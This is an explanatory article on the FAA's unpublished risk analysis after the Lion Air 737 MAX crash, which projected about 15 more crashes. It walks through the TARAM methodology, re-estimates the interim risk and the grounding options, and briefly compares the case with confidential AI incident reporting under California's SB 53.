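# Regulators withholding alarming safety findings: the FAA after the Lion Air crash

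## The two crashes and the analysis that was not published

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Between the crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that had certified the aircraft, calculated that about 15 more would follow if the fault behind the first was never fixed. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the faulty software, and it did not publish the calculation. A committee of the US House of Representatives published it a year later.

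Much of the public record comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Its main account is its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation, an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, and it makes a case against both Boeing and the FAA. The documents and testimony it quotes are more reliable than its conclusions.

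### What the FAA does

A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner in the United States until the FAA has approved the design by issuing a type certificate. The agency must then oversee the aircraft's safety for as long as it flies. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Summary of Subject Matter* (2019), a staff memo for an earlier hearing, about 1,370 people in the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service do both jobs, and the safety of aircraft already in service takes priority over new approvals. When they find an unsafe condition, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct it, or ground the type, forbidding it to fly. Authorities abroad make their own decisions about their airspace.

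The FAA authorizes manufacturers' employees to carry out many of the inspections and tests on its behalf, and oversees them. The agency said that roughly 45 of its staff oversaw a Boeing organization with 1,500 members, in written answers printed in the record of the December 2019 hearing, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Much of the detailed knowledge of a Boeing aircraft is therefore held at Boeing. The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, after a five-year process that included 297 test flights.

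### MCAS and the single sensor

The system at fault was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which is flight-control software. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, grows too large. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they worsened the nose's tendency to pitch up when this angle was already high. MCAS countered that tendency by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It did so without any command from the pilots, and only when they were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

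Boeing slides from November 2018, in the hearing record, describe how a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, and two flight control computers that alternate from flight to flight. MCAS used only the active computer's sensor. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS did not compare it with the other sensor's reading and pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was nowhere near a stall.

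Each time MCAS activated, it moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. Pulling back on the control column did not interrupt it. The pilots could reverse the movement with a thumb switch on the column, but this also reset MCAS, which would start again five seconds after they released the switch if the reading was still high. If they did not fully undo each movement, the nose-down setting built up until even a hard pull on the column could not hold the nose level. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to use a pair of cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moved the stabilizer, then adjust the stabilizer by hand. They had to work this out while dealing with other effects of the same false reading, which could include a shaking control column, heavier controls and a warning that the airspeed readings disagreed.

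### The two flights

On 28 October 2018, MCAS began pushing down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Denpasar to Jakarta. A mechanic in Denpasar had fitted a refurbished sensor before the flight. A third pilot, riding in the spare cockpit seat, recognized what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, according to the House committee's final report.

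A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. The left and right sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it. The aircraft hit the Java Sea within 13 minutes of takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It ordered airlines to revise their flight manuals so that crews would treat an unwanted nose-down movement as a "runaway stabilizer", an emergency whose existing procedure ends with the crew using the cutout switches. The directive did not mention MCAS because the FAA had deleted the name from the draft. Most MAX pilots first heard of the system three days later, when Boeing described it in a message to airlines.

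Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 in an aircraft with no known technical trouble. Soon after takeoff its left sensor failed, and MCAS activated four times. This crew did cut off the electric trim, the central step in the procedure that the FAA's directive required as an interim remedy. But they had left the engines at takeoff power, and according to the committee's staff memo, the air load on the tail at very high speed can make it nearly impossible to move the stabilizer by hand. They switched the electric system back on, the nose went down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight with 157 people aboard.

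### The timeline and the finding

| Date | Days since Lion Air crash | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | 0 | Lion Air 610 crashes; 189 people die |
| 7 November 2018 | 9 | The FAA issues its emergency airworthiness directive |
| 10 November 2018 | 12 | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines |
| 3 December 2018 | 35 | FAA staff complete the risk analysis |
| 11 December 2018 | 43 | The Corrective Action Review Board, a group of FAA staff in Seattle, reviews it |
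| 14 February 2019 | 108 | FAA officials brief two senior members of the House committee on the crash |
| 10 March 2019 | 132 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashes; 157 people die |
| 13 March 2019 | 135 | The FAA grounds the 737 MAX |
| 11 December 2019 | 408 | The House committee releases the analysis |

FAA staff calculated that, if MCAS stayed as it was, the 737 MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths. The estimate was for a projected fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years and already accounted for the November directive.

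The figure was thus an estimate of what would happen if the software was never fixed. Boeing was already working on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019. When the document came out, FlightGlobal reported that Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, said the agency had run the calculation to help decide how quickly to require the fix. The second crash happened 97 days after the analysis, while the old software was still in use.

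### Three things that "withholding" can mean

Descriptions of the document differed when it was released. Aerospace America accurately called the analysis "previously unreleased". Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) said the agency had conducted it "privately", which hints at secrecy. Peter DeFazio, the Oregon Democrat who chaired the House committee, said that it "never saw the light of day" outside the FAA and Boeing. These descriptions could refer to at least three different failings, each requiring different evidence, though a reader could take any of them as an accusation of a cover-up.

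An agency may leave a document unpublished *by routine*. It produces many internal papers and releases few of them, and the question of releasing a particular one never comes up. The evidence that this happened at the FAA is good. The agency told FlightGlobal that it regularly uses such analyses as one of several safety tools. The form that went to the review board has markings for export-controlled and proprietary material on page after page, and DeFazio remarked at the hearing that the FAA apparently "stamps everything Export Controlled". This suggests habit more than a decision about this one document. The markings still affected the release of the papers, because DeFazio took the precaution of first asking the committee to agree formally that withholding them was "contrary to the national interest".

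Staff may also fail to *pass a finding on* to a superior, an airline or a pilot who needs it to act. This is separate from publication, because an agency can warn every airline by confidential letter without publishing anything, or post a document online that no pilot opens. The evidence that this happened at the FAA is suggestive but incomplete. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official at the time, told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of the December analysis. The House committee's final report could not establish who else in the senior leadership had known of it, because the FAA declined to answer that question and did not hand over its internal messages on the subject.

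*Hiding on purpose* is the gravest charge. It means that someone understood the finding and deliberately kept it from others. Good evidence of that intent would be an instruction to keep quiet or a knowingly false answer. The closest thing in the record is a briefing on 14 February 2019, ten weeks after the analysis, at which Bahrami and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off" to DeFazio and to Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee. If Bahrami did not know of the analysis, as he says, then the finding had not been passed up the agency. If he did know, the briefing was a much more serious matter. The committee did not show that he knew, and the FAA still held the messages that might settle the question when the committee reported.

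The deletion of MCAS from the November directive was deliberate, but it is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. It came almost four weeks before the December analysis existed, and it removed the name of a system, not an estimate of risk. The FAA said it did this because an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who testified at the hearing, thought the decision left pilots with a poor understanding of what they were facing. Even if she was right, that does not show that anyone hid the analysis. On the present evidence, the FAA left the analysis unpublished as a matter of routine and probably failed to pass it on to everyone who needed it, but deliberate concealment is unproven.

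### Why the case matters for AI

Legislators are now setting up ways for government offices to learn of dangerous AI events before the public does, and sometimes without the public learning of them at all. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports in confidence. Confidentiality is sensible partly because companies may say more when rivals and attackers cannot read their reports. But if the office misjudges a report, or files it without acting, few people outside could notice. The FAA had decades of experience, the legal power to ground aircraft and a numerical method for estimating risk, yet the public did not see its analysis until a congressional committee released it. It is unclear whether an office new to AI would do better.

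The comparison is limited because the FAA was withholding its own analysis, whereas an office that receives AI incident reports will mostly be withholding companies' reports. When an agency has done the analysis itself, its staff already understand the danger, or have at least put a number on it, but outsiders may not know there is anything to ask for, so the agency needs a way to release its conclusion. When a company has sent in a report, the company knows what is in it and can warn its own customers, but the agency may never reach a conclusion, because it may not have read the report closely or had the expertise to see what it implied. The agency may also be legally required to keep the company's secrets.

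The 737 MAX case also partly fits the second situation. On 17 December 2018, two weeks after the FAA finished its analysis, Boeing briefed agency officials on how it had developed and certified MCAS. Boeing listed several failures it had not fully analyzed, including false data from a single sensor, and concluded that none of this broke any rule. An FAA office began its own review in January and by 8 February had written a draft, also finding no violation. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and the FAA never finished it.

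In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of having shared this with the FAA, so the staff who estimated the risk in December 2018 probably did not know about it.

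## Estimating the risk: how the FAA arrived at 15 more crashes

The FAA engineers who assessed the 737 MAX in December 2018 used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), a procedure for estimating how many fatal accidents a known fault will cause if nobody corrects it. The FAA introduced TARAM in 2011. Before that, the agency had no formal method for assessing non-engine faults in airliners already in service, and its engineers relied mostly on judgment, according to the FAA's draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*.

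FAA staff use TARAM to decide whether a fault is serious enough to require a correction and, if so, how quickly airlines must make it. The result informs these decisions but does not dictate them. No score obliges the FAA to ground an aircraft, as a committee of experts noted in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, did the review under contract to the FAA.

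### The formula for random failures

Some faults, such as metal fatigue, become more likely as an aircraft ages. Others are equally likely at any age, and FAA engineers treat these as random. The form that went to the review board, reproduced in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's hearing record, shows that they treated the MAX fault as random. For such faults the calculation is a multiplication:

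fleet risk = expected occurrences × chance that an occurrence becomes an accident × share of occupants killed

The FAA writes this as R = (F × U × Σ × T) × CP × FIR. The table defines each variable and gives its value in an invented example from a draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*. The 2011 version was in force when the engineers assessed the MAX, but the basic formula is the same in both.

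| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the FAA's example |
|---|---|---|
| F | Frequency of the fault per flight hour | 1.04 in a million |
| U | Hours that each aircraft flies per day | 2.1 |
| Σ | Average number of aircraft flying | 335 |
| T | Days until the last aircraft retires | 12,053 (33 years) |
| CP | Conditional probability: the chance that one occurrence leads to an accident | 0.005 |
| FIR | Fatal injury ratio: the average share of those aboard who die in such an accident | 0.68 |

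The fault in the example is a short circuit in a capacitor in the passenger entertainment system. It has happened nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, which gives F. The fleet will fly about 8.5 million more hours before it retires, so engineers should expect about 8.8 more short circuits. One short circuit in nine burns through the unit's casing, one burn-through in 20 starts a fire that the crew cannot control, and nine such fires in ten bring the aircraft down. Multiplying these three probabilities gives a conditional probability of 0.005. Multiplying 8.8 by 0.005 and then by 0.68 gives a fleet risk of 0.03.

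Some of these inputs are more reliable than others. The nine short circuits are a count, and the FAA takes its fatal injury ratios from past accidents. But the engineer in the example has to estimate the chance of an uncontrollable fire, with advice from senior colleagues. The draft gives two values for that chance, 1 in 20 in the explanation and 1 in 4 on the worksheet. Using 1 in 4 would raise the fleet risk fivefold, to 0.15.

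The result is a number of "weighted events", in which each crash is weighted by the share of people aboard who die, so a crash that kills half of them counts as a half. Multiplying the result by the number of people on a typical aircraft gives the expected deaths. The guideline for the whole remaining life of a fleet is 0.02 weighted events, or about a 1-in-50 chance of a single crash with no survivors. If the fleet risk is higher than that, the FAA normally treats the fault as a safety issue that needs a mandatory correction.

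A separate guideline covers individual risk, the chance per flight hour that the fault will kill a given person aboard. It is calculated as F × CP × FIR and does not depend on the size of the fleet. The draft handbook sets the guideline at one in ten million. Above one in a million, the FAA should consider urgent action, and above one in 100,000, airlines should not carry passengers on the aircraft for any length of time. The agency needs both measures because a fault in a handful of aircraft may cause few expected deaths but still be very dangerous to the people flying in them.

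None of these guidelines is zero. The National Academies wrote that "the only absolutely safe aircraft is one that is out of service." At the hearing, Dickson, the head of the FAA, objected to any suggestion that his staff considered some level of accidents acceptable. He was right about their aim, but to compare faults, the agency has to set a level of risk below which it will not order a correction.

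### The figures for the 737 MAX

The engineers could not count occurrences of the design flaw in MCAS, because every MAX had it on every flight. In such cases, the FAA tells its engineers to count another event in the chain leading to the accident. For the MAX, the natural choice was a falsely high sensor reading that triggered MCAS.

The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. The fleet risk came to 15.4, or 770 times the guideline of 0.02, with 2,920.9 expected deaths. Dividing the deaths by the fleet risk gives about 190 people per aircraft, almost exactly the number on the Lion Air flight.

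The 15.4 weighted events equal 15.4 crashes only if nobody survives any of them. The House committee read the figure this way, which is a reasonable assumption for a dive into the ground or the sea. If the engineers had used the ratio of 0.68 from the capacitor example, the same result would have meant about 23 crashes. On the committee's reading, and with one activation in 100 ending in a crash, the calculation implies about 1,540 false activations of MCAS over the life of the fleet.

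Some accounts of the analysis put that life at 30 years and others at 45. Both may be right. If Boeing went on building the MAX for 15 years and each aircraft flew for 30, the last would retire after 45. The FAA lets engineers multiply the total number of aircraft by the average time each will fly, or the average number flying by the total time until the last one retires. They must not multiply the two totals, because that would count years before many of the aircraft were built or after they had retired. The figure of 4,800 was many times the number of MAXs then flying, so it was probably the total that the FAA expected Boeing to build, which should be multiplied by 30 years.

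Accounts also conflict on whether the estimate of 15.4 crashes assumes that pilots had the November directive. It does, and the only correction it leaves out is the new software. DeFazio said in his opening statement that the analysis assumed 99 crews in 100 could comply with the directive and react successfully within ten seconds. The board's form also cites the November directive by number and describes the software change as the subject of a second one. The confusion is understandable because the FAA calls the figure the "uncorrected" fleet risk, and the directive could be considered a correction.

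DeFazio compared the result with "10 to the minus 9", the one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour that engineers use as the limit for catastrophic failures when they certify a new design. The two numbers are in different units, since 15.4 is a count for thousands of aircraft over decades. As a rough comparison, if each MAX flies 3,500 hours a year, or nine and a half hours a day, the fault would cause about three fatal accidents per 100 million flight hours, some 30 times the limit. DeFazio was right that the MAX fell short of the standard, although the FAA warns its engineers not to use TARAM to judge whether an earlier certification was valid.

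If one crew in 100 failed, the same rough calculation puts the individual risk at three in 100 million, below the guideline of one in ten million. The added danger to a passenger on any given MAX flight would have been small, and the estimate reached 15 crashes mainly because such a large fleet would make so many flights. This helps explain how the same engineers could find the fault unsafe without regarding it as an emergency.

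Boeing had already reached a similar view of the fault. On 15 November 2018, its safety review board judged that the chance of a false sensor reading, followed by the wrong crew response, causing a catastrophe was greater than one in a billion per flight. The board moved the problem from a category called "other" to one for threats to the whole aircraft. The FAA's form, which went to its own board the following month, records that Boeing considered the fault a safety issue. Neither Boeing nor the FAA disputed that the MAX needed a fix.

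### One crew in a hundred

How soon the fix was needed depended heavily on the share of crews that fail. If the engineers' other assumptions stay the same, the number of crashes rises in direct proportion to that share. The table uses the figures above and again assumes 3,500 flight hours a year.

| Share of crews that fail | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Risk to a person aboard, per 100 million flight hours |
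|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 (FAA assumption) | 15.4 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 31 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 153 |

The lower rows show which of the FAA's conclusions would still hold if it was wrong about the pilots. They are not forecasts, because the FAA would have grounded the aircraft long before it had crashed 154 times. The fleet risk would fall to 0.02 only if no more than one crew in about 77,000 failed, so the fault was unsafe on any believable assumption. The judgment about individual risk depended much more on the assumed failure rate. That risk would reach the guideline of ten per 100 million hours if one crew in 30 failed, and if one in three failed, it would reach 100 per 100 million, the level at which the FAA should consider urgent action.

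Boeing had evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. The test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in 2012 was by profession better prepared for a malfunction than an ordinary airline crew. Boeing also described the danger of a ten-second delay in a document of June 2018, less than five months before the Lion Air crash. The hearing record includes a slide that the committee's staff based on that document, under the heading "10 seconds catastrophic".

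One slow response is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and the pilot was testing an earlier version of MCAS, which Boeing expanded during flight tests some years later. The pilot also had no directive to follow. But the FAA's engineers assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond within about the time this pilot exceeded. If they had seen the result, they would at least have had a reason to try a higher failure rate. The National Academies found that the FAA often depends on manufacturers for this kind of information, and that manufacturers can largely decide how much of their underlying data to share.

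The length of the procedure also made failure more likely. A crew had to complete five steps, from noticing the nose move to adjusting the stabilizer by hand. If crews completed each step correctly 98 percent of the time, about one crew in ten would still get at least one step wrong. For 99 crews in 100 to complete all five, each step would have to succeed about 99.8 percent of the time.

Even this calculation understates the risk, because it treats the steps as independent. The false reading that set off MCAS also set off the warnings that made MCAS hard to recognize, and a crew that was late with the first step had less time for the others. According to the National Academies, this kind of dependence usually makes later failures more likely.

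Engineers in the nuclear industry and at NASA use human reliability analysis for problems like this. They divide a response into small tasks, take the error rate for each from simulator sessions or other data, adjust the rates for conditions such as stress, fatigue and training, and then combine them. The National Academies found that TARAM had no proper way to assess how reliably crews perform in a given situation. When FAA engineers lacked data on conditional probabilities, they mainly used their own judgment.

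### Testing the estimate against the crashes

In its draft handbook, the FAA tells engineers to check their inputs by using them to "predict" past accidents. If a fault has already caused two accidents, applying the same frequency and conditional probability to the hours already flown should give a number close to two. The following rough version of that test for the MAX is an illustration and does not reconstruct the FAA's own calculations.

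A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes come to about one per 9,350 aircraft-years. Boeing delivered 74 MAXs in 2017, starting in May, and 256 in 2018. At a steady pace within each year, they would have accumulated about 170 aircraft-years by the day of the Lion Air crash. Deliveries sped up during each year, so the true total was lower, perhaps 160. For 160 aircraft-years, the model would predict 0.017 crashes, or about a 1-in-60 chance of at least one.

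This does not show that the FAA's estimate was wrong by a factor of 60, because the agency made the calculation in response to a crash. Regulators follow many faults in many fleets, and occasionally an unlikely one will cause an early accident. If they estimate the risk only of faults that have just caused an accident, their estimates will tend to look too low even when they are sound. The one-in-100 figure was also for pilots who had received the directive, which the Lion Air pilots had not.

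The two main inputs can be tested separately. The FAA's result implies 1,540 false activations, or one per 94 aircraft-years. At that rate, the fleet should have had 1.7 in the 160 aircraft-years it had flown. False activations occurred on two flights, the one that crashed and the one the day before. This close match is only weak support for the estimate, because the engineers may have derived the frequency from those same flights.

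The conditional probability has weaker support. One of the two flights crashed, and the crew of the other had a third pilot's help. The FAA was therefore relying on its directive to cut the failure rate from something like one in two to one in 100. Two flights are far too few to establish the first rate, and the directive surely did some good, but no experience showed that it had reduced failures that much.

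The Ethiopian crash is a fairer test because it came after the directive. About 350 MAXs were in service during the 97 days between the analysis and that crash, which adds up to a little over 90 aircraft-years. Under the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash in that period was about 1 in 100. Hindsight distorts this comparison too, since few people would have looked closely at the analysis without the second crash. Still, the Ethiopian flight was the only known activation after the directive, and an activation is 50 times more likely to end in a crash if half of all crews fail than if one in 100 does.

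DeFazio used a simpler count at the hearing: crews had survived one of three known activations, "essentially a 33-percent success rate", and the rate was only 50 percent even before the Ethiopian crash. He combined crews who had the directive with crews who did not, and three cases are too few to establish a percentage. But they were the only cases from airline service, and they did not support a 99 percent success rate.

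### The National Academies review

The National Academies committee that reviewed TARAM in 2022 thought that its definitions of risk and its basic approach of following a chain of events from a fault to an accident were reasonable. The committee mostly criticized how the FAA handled uncertainty.

FAA engineers gave their superiors a single number for each risk, with no range. The National Academies recommended comparing the whole range of plausible values with the guideline. The decision is clear if the entire range lies on one side. If the range straddles the guideline, the agency should collect more data or give more weight to other principles, such as having a backup for any function that safety depends on. On the 737 MAX, ranges would have distinguished fleet risk from individual risk, which the figure of 15.4 did not. The fleet risk was so far above its guideline that even a wide range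 would not have changed the decision. The range for individual risk would have crossed its guideline, so the engineers would have had to tell the board that they did not know how urgent the problem was.

The engineers sometimes tested how much a result depended on one input by changing that input and leaving the rest alone. But they did so at their own discretion, with no guidance on how far to change it. The National Academies considered this no substitute for a full uncertainty analysis, in which all the uncertain inputs vary together. They also found no documented way of estimating the chance of software errors, a serious gap when software can turn a sensor failure into a dive.

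The data had weaknesses as well. The FAA's main system for sharing safety information did not cover airline operations worldwide, and both MAX crashes happened to foreign airlines. Engineers could also wait months for the results of a request. The National Academies added that an estimate for a new aircraft usually can't be checked against experience because there is so little of it. The rough test above has the same problem, since one more or one fewer crash would change its result completely.

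The FAA had little chance of checking a result against events, so it needed people who could check the reasoning. The National Academies learned that the agency had only one recognized expert on TARAM and no formal training program. It also had no documented process for independent review of the calculations or the decisions based on them. An outside reviewer could have asked where the figure of one crew in 100 came from, even without Boeing's simulator data.

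The committee made 13 recommendations, most with deadlines of six to 18 months. It wanted the FAA to appoint several experts within six months and study independent review within a year. Within 18 months, the agency was to start measuring how flight crews perform in a wide range of conditions and report on the effort.

### The revised handbook

The FAA has since drafted a replacement for the 2011 handbook. The draft cites a later edition of the agency's safety rules than the one the National Academies examined, so the FAA probably wrote it after the review. It is unclear whether the FAA has adopted the draft. The published text leaves the date of issue blank, and the policy statement that would bring it into effect is marked "DRAFT".

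Its most relevant change concerns uncertainty. When engineers estimate an input by judgment, the FAA now recommends that they repeat the calculation with a high and a low value, particularly if the consequences are severe or the input concerns human reliability. They should also record how confident they are in each figure. Under these instructions, the engineers assessing the MAX would probably have tried a failure rate worse than one crew in 100, and the board would have seen how quickly the individual risk rose.

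The draft still requires engineers to give their best estimate. They may not inflate a risk to be on the safe side, because exaggerating one danger could draw staff and money away from a worse one. They should also avoid setting every doubtful input to its worst value at once. This is sensible for an agency that has to rank many faults, but it works less well when the best estimate is little more than a guess and the worst case is another crash. The FAA makes some allowance for this when a correction is meant to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident, by cutting the acceptable risk until the fix is in place to a third of the usual limit.

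For large airliners, the draft also replaces the fleet guideline of 0.02 weighted events with a guideline of three expected deaths. On an aircraft carrying 190 people, three deaths equal about 0.016 weighted events, so the new guideline is slightly stricter. The MAX, with 2,921 expected deaths, would have far exceeded either one.

The draft offers less on the pilots themselves. A database now in development should let engineers search old analyses for the assumptions colleagues made about crew responses, and agency specialists can help with simulations. But those assumptions are not measurements, and the draft contains neither the crew performance data that the National Academies asked for nor a requirement for independent review. An engineer who lacks data on how crews will react to a new emergency may still rely on "informed engineering judgment".

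## Choosing an action: keep flying, restrict or ground

By December 2018, the FAA and Boeing were both sure that the 737 MAX needed new software. It was harder to decide what airlines should do until they could install it. The estimate of 15 crashes over the fleet's lifetime was little help, because most of that risk came from aircraft that Boeing had not yet built.

### The options in December 2018

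The FAA could rely on its November directive, require pilots to practice the failure in a simulator, stop Boeing from delivering more aircraft with the old software, or ground the fleet.

The directive was the cheapest choice because airlines only had to revise their flight manuals and no aircraft left service. The FAA meant it to be temporary. According to The Business Standard's *Events in Boeing's 737 MAX crisis*, the agency and Boeing said on 13 November that they were evaluating the need for software or design changes. Dickson, the head of the FAA, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in writing that the agency had settled on a design change by the time it issued the directive. Until the change was ready, safety would depend on crews recognizing the failure and carrying out the procedure in time.

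Training could have made that more likely. Canada adopted the FAA's directive and, according to Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), was then the only country to require extra crew training as well as new procedures. No Canadian crew is known to have faced a false activation of MCAS afterwards, so it is unclear how much the training would have helped.

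The FAA did discuss training with Boeing that winter, but only for the new software, so the talks gave no new training to pilots flying with the old software. On 13 December, the chair of the FAA board that evaluates pilot training for the MAX asked Boeing for a proposal. Boeing replied on 30 January that pilots moving from the previous 737 needed only Level A training, which consists of reading written material. It maintained that the MCAS differences did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". On 1 March the chair agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned Boeing that it was proceeding "at risk". The chair doubted that MCAS qualified for Level A, which is for changes that remain safe even if a pilot forgets the material or never reads it. Simulator tests were scheduled for 13 March, the day the FAA grounded the aircraft.

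The FAA could also have limited the number of aircraft at risk. A new airliner needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers, so the agency could have held back certificates until the software was ready. Instead, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes, and the worldwide fleet grew to 387.

Only grounding would have removed the risk completely, but the FAA had no legal power to ground the aircraft worldwide. Its March 2019 grounding order covered US airlines and flights in US territory, and US airlines had only 74 of the 387 aircraft. Other countries would probably have followed an FAA grounding, because the agency had certified the design.

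### What the board decided

The FAA's Corrective Action Review Board, a group of staff in Seattle, considered the problem on 11 December. The form sent to the board proposed letting the MAX keep flying until airlines had installed the new software, which a second directive would require. The risk in the meantime was "sufficiently low to allow continued operations", according to the form, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reproduced in its hearing record.

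Boeing was also developing a smaller version, the 737-7, which the FAA had not yet certified. According to the form, the 737-7 would have an equivalent MCAS change from the day of its certification. The FAA therefore planned to certify the new version only with the correction, while the existing fleet flew without it. Regulators often make this distinction because requiring a change before an aircraft enters service is much less disruptive than withdrawing aircraft already in service. But passengers on the existing aircraft would bear the risk until the fleet was corrected.

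The length of that period was uncertain. On 27 November, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the software would be ready in "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA's estimate was July 2019, about seven months after the board met.

The board's plan was based on a separate calculation of the risk before the fix. In the draft revision of the FAA's *TARAM Handbook*, the limit for this risk is three expected deaths, or 0.02 weighted events. The limit applies only to faults that do not need urgent action. For faults that do, the agency goes straight to an emergency directive or another fast procedure.

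The risk table on the board's form is hard to read in the printed hearing record, but it appears to show an interim risk of 2.01 expected deaths against a guideline of three. Another entry, apparently 0.01 weighted events against a guideline of 0.02, fits this reading, because 0.01 of a crash on an aircraft carrying 190 people is about two deaths. The MAX thus exceeded the lifetime guideline hundreds of times over but met the interim one, so the board could require a fix without grounding the fleet.

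### From a lifetime to seven months

The lifetime estimate of 15.4 crashes, or one per 9,350 aircraft-years, also gives a figure for the interim period. (The engineers assumed that a crash would kill everyone aboard and, for every 100 of them, five people on the ground. Strictly, this makes the figure 14.7 crashes, a difference too small to matter here.)

In early December 2018, airlines had about 300 MAXs, and Boeing was delivering roughly 33 a month. At that pace, the fleet would have averaged about 415 aircraft over the next seven months:

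415 aircraft × 7/12 of a year = 242 aircraft-years

242 ÷ 9,350 = 0.026 expected crashes

0.026 × 190 people = 4.9 expected deaths

Under the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash before the fix was about 1 in 39. The lifetime figure of 15 crashes comes from the same estimate, but it does not mean that the FAA expected another crash within months.

The result is still more than twice the figure on the form and exceeds the guideline of three deaths. An interim risk of 2.01 deaths corresponds to about 99 aircraft-years, which the growing fleet would have flown by mid-March 2019. The engineers may have assumed an earlier fix or left some aircraft out of the count. A Boeing worksheet from November appears to use a fleet of 560 aircraft, the company's estimate of the fleet's size before the correction. At 33 deliveries a month, the fleet would have reached that size around the end of July.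 If the FAA's engineers had used Boeing's fleet size and the July date, they would probably have found that the MAX failed the interim test.

Under the draft handbook, engineers also work out how long the agency has to make airlines correct a fault, by calculating when expected deaths will reach the interim guideline. For the MAX, the rough figures above put that date in late April 2019. The FAA tells its engineers to use the date for planning and not directly for safety decisions, so missing it would not have grounded the aircraft. But the board could have seen from it that July was late. By July the fleet would have been so large that each further month of delay added almost one expected death.

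All of this assumes that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The next table keeps the other assumptions and changes only that one.

| Share of crews that fail | Expected crashes in seven months | Chance of at least one crash | Expected deaths | Days until expected deaths reach three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (FAA assumption) | 0.026 | 2.6% | 4.9 | 143 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.26 | 23% | 49 | 18 |
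| 1 in 3 | 0.86 | 58% | 164 | 5 |

If one crew in ten failed, the FAA had less than three weeks to correct the fault, and eight of those days had passed when the board met. If one in three failed, the time had run out before the board met, and a crash before July was more likely than not. At about that failure rate, the risk to each passenger also reached the level at which the FAA should consider urgent action, so the interim guideline would no longer have applied.

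The same figures give a rough estimate of what grounding would have achieved. On the FAA's assumption, airlines would have had to ground one aircraft for 49 years to prevent one expected death. The time falls to five years if one crew in ten failed, and to 18 months if one in three did. An agency could reasonably hesitate to ground a fleet at 49 years per death prevented, but it would be hard to defend keeping the aircraft in service at 18 months.

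Stopping deliveries in early December would have cut the expected deaths over the seven months by a little over a quarter, from 4.9 to about 3.6. It would have reduced the hours flown before the Ethiopian crash by only about an eighth. More reliable crews would have made a much larger difference. If training had cut the share of crews that failed from one in 10 to one in 20, it would have halved the risk on every aircraft.

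### The FAA's defense and the committee's reply

DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked Dickson at the December 2019 hearing whether the FAA should have grounded the MAX after seeing the analysis. Dickson replied that the FAA was a "data-driven organization" and that at the time it "really didn't know what the root cause" of the Lion Air accident was.

The committee considered this inconsistent with Dickson's written answers, in which he said the FAA knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had sent false information to the flight control computer and that MCAS had then pushed the nose down. The December 2018 form supports the committee's view, since its title describes how MCAS responds to a sensor that has "failed high".

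Both statements can be true, because "root cause" has more than one meaning. Indonesian investigators took a year to finish their account of the Lion Air crash, which had to cover the repair of the sensor and the actions of the crew as well as the software. The FAA did not have that account in December 2018, but it did not need it to know that the aircraft had a fault that could cause another crash. If the agency really was unsure why the aircraft had crashed, it also had less reason to trust a calculation that the remaining risk was low.

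Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, made a different argument when committee staff asked whether several discoveries after the Lion Air crash, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, had raised serious red flags. He said they had not, because the design of the flight deck was "based on pilot intervention and action". Boeing had similarly told the American Airlines pilots that MCAS did not really have a single point of failure, because a trained pilot was part of the system.

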